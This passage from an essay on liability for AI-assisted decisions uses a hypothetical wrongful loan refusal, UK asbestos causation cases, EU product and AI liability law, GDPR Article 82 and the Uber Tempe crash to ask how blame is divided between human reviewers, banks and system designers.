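Replaying the case can help show who or what caused the refusal. If the employee had made only one of the two mistakes, correcting it would have changed the refusal to a loan approval. The inspector would then know which answer led to the refusal, although she would still have to find out why he gave it.

With two wrong answers, correcting one at a time does not work:

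| Answer corrected | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36 | Refusal |
| Winter work only | 48 | Refusal |
| Job changes only | 45 | Refusal |
| Both | 57 | Loan |

Either mistake alone was enough for her loan to be refused. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the mistake, and by this test neither mistake caused the refusal. Correcting both answers at once shows that the mistakes together caused it, but doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

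A replay that corrects one answer also keeps the later ones, even though the employee might have answered those differently too. Perhaps he counted the job changes against the applicant only because he thought she had no job to return to. If he had seen the contract, he would have recognised the pattern of seasonal work and answered both questions correctly. The missing page would then have caused the whole refusal, but a replay that corrects only the answer about winter work still ends at 48. The log looks the same whether he made two separate mistakes or one mistake that led to the other.

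The inspector could ask the employee what he would have answered, but the employee knows the outcome and has a reason to protect himself. It would be better to give the file, with the contract visible, to other employees who do not know the outcome. If 17 out of 20 disregard the job changes, he probably would have too. This is not proof, but English civil courts decide many disputed facts on the balance of probabilities.

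"Unavoidable" is therefore too strong for a short exchange with a good log, though closer to the truth for a long one. With 20 answers, an inspector might have to try 20 single corrections, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A computer can run all of these, but the bank can't ask employees to reconsider the later answers for each case.

The trade-off also makes simple setups look better than they are, because the last person to act is easy to identify but may not be the one most responsible. In Tempe, there was one operator and a detailed record of the final seconds, yet investigators still found important causes in the car's design and the company's management. When only one human action is visible, it is also easier to make the person who took it a moral crumple zone.

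Walker-Munro and Assaad, who write about soldiers working with machines, agree that two-way communication makes it harder to say which of them made a decision. They conclude that liability should depend on how the human and the machine interacted in each case.

### Borrowing from the asbestos cases

Chiodo and colleagues propose a legal solution based on UK cases about mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers with the disease had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers. Medical evidence could not show whose asbestos had caused the cancer, so under the ordinary rules a worker could not prove a claim against any of them. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed claims against employers that had wrongfully exposed a worker to asbestos and so "materially increased the risk" of the disease.

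In Barker v Corus (2006), the court limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Suppose a worker spent 20 years at three employers with similar levels of asbestos, and his damages are £200,000:

| Employer | Years of exposure | Share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | £100,000 |
| B | 6 | 30% | £60,000 |
| C | 4 | 20% | £40,000 |

If C is bankrupt, the worker loses £40,000. Parliament changed this a few months later with the Compensation Act 2006. A worker with mesothelioma can now claim the full £200,000 from A, which can then seek contributions from the others.

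For an involved interaction, Chiodo and colleagues would let courts hold liable anyone who materially increased the risk of failure, for example by overworking or failing to train the reviewer, or by using extremely biased training data. The companies that built and used the system could then be liable, which would give them a reason to prevent failures.

Working out the shares would be difficult. A court can add up years of exposure, but a bad screen and a heavy workload can make each other worse. Suppose tests with planted errors show these rates of wrongful refusal:

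| Conditions | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|
| Good screen, normal workload | 2% |
| Bad screen, normal workload | 5% |
| Good screen, heavy workload | 4% |
| Bad screen, heavy workload | 10% |

Together, the screen and the workload add 8 percentage points. The screen accounts for 3 of these points if the court considers it first, and 6 if the court considers the workload first. Suppose the seasonal worker could not get to the resort without a car and lost 8,400 euros in winter wages. Even if the court ignored the 2 per cent of refusals that would have happened anyway, the company that designed the screen could owe from 3,150 to 6,300 euros.

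Critics of the asbestos decisions also say that the judges relied on public policy instead of legal principle. Chiodo and colleagues reply that similarly good policy reasons exist for not making reviewers scapegoats. But the asbestos rule was meant to compensate seriously ill workers, and it might not protect reviewers. A careless employee also increases the risk, so an applicant could sue him too. Under a rule like the Compensation Act's, he could be liable for the full amount, although most applicants would prefer to sue the bank. A rule like Barker's would limit his liability to his share.

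In the asbestos cases, courts relaxed the normal rules for proving causation because medical proof was impossible. If a replay can identify the mistake that caused a refusal, there is less reason to relax them. Their approach is easier to defend when a replay leaves the cause uncertain. Even then, a company might benefit from keeping poor records, so courts would need to be able to count a missing log against it.

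### Current liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can also presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely.

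The directive counters the moral crumple zone because it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim when another person's conduct also contributed to the harm. If a defective self-driving car injured a pedestrian, its manufacturer could not reduce the compensation by blaming an inattentive driver.

The directive would probably not help the seasonal worker. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself.

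The AI Liability Directive might have helped her more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier to sue over someone's fault, partly by letting courts presume that the fault had influenced an AI system's output.

The proposal was not meant to cover harm from a human decision for which AI had only supplied information or advice, because the Commission considered such harm easier to trace to a person. It might therefore not have covered an endpoint action. It would have been more likely to cover an involved interaction in which the system calculates the final result. Chiodo and colleagues similarly claim that a single human decision at the end is easier to attribute.

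Without that directive, the applicant has to rely on national law and data protection law. Article 82 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept in similar form, lets people claim compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. A controller can avoid liability if it proves it was not in any way responsible. If several organisations are responsible for the same harm, each is liable to the claimant for all of it and can recover shares from the others, much as under the Compensation Act.

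In GP v juris (2024), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company cannot escape this liability merely by saying that someone acting under its authority made the mistake, so the bank could not defend itself just by blaming the employee. The applicant would still have to prove that the bank breached the GDPR, for example by using inaccurate data about her, and that the breach caused her loss. The problem of the two wrong answers could then arise again.

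### What a reviewer can fairly be held to

Chiodo and colleagues oppose putting all the liability on the reviewer unless he was deliberately malicious or seriously negligent. Even then, they expect the system's designers to have built in checks on his conduct. This leaves open how to treat ordinary carelessness. A fair answer depends on what the employee could see and do at the time:

| What happened | What the employee should answer for | What the bank should answer for |
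|---|---|---|
| He had time to read the contract on his screen but did not | His carelessness | Correcting the decision and checking for similar mistakes |
| He had two minutes for a file that needed ten | Reporting the problem if he could | The workload |
| The system hid the contract | Nothing, unless he knew and said nothing | Finding and fixing the fault, with the provider's help |
| He knowingly gave a false answer | His dishonesty | Compensating the applicant and improving its controls |

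In the last case, the bank may be entitled to dismiss him, but the applicant should not have to recover her losses from him. She also needs the bank to reconsider her application quickly, which it can do without first settling who was to blame.

Baum and colleagues argue that someone who puts an AI agent to work must answer for what it does even if she did nothing wrong, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this "strict moral answerability". At the bank, it would apply mainly to the managers who chose the system, set the workload and decided how much to test. Those managers should explain a wrongful refusal to the applicant even if nobody was negligent.

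Baum and colleagues also draw on a theory of meaningful human control, which requires at least one person involved in designing or operating a system to understand what it can do and to be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it. The bank should identify that person before it starts using the system. An employee who sees only three questions and has no say over the rest is a poor candidate for that role.

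By this standard, it was fair to hold Vasquez responsible for looking away from the road for long periods. But Uber decided to remove the second operator and disable Volvo's emergency braking, and its managers had months to consider what might happen if a lone operator stopped paying attention.
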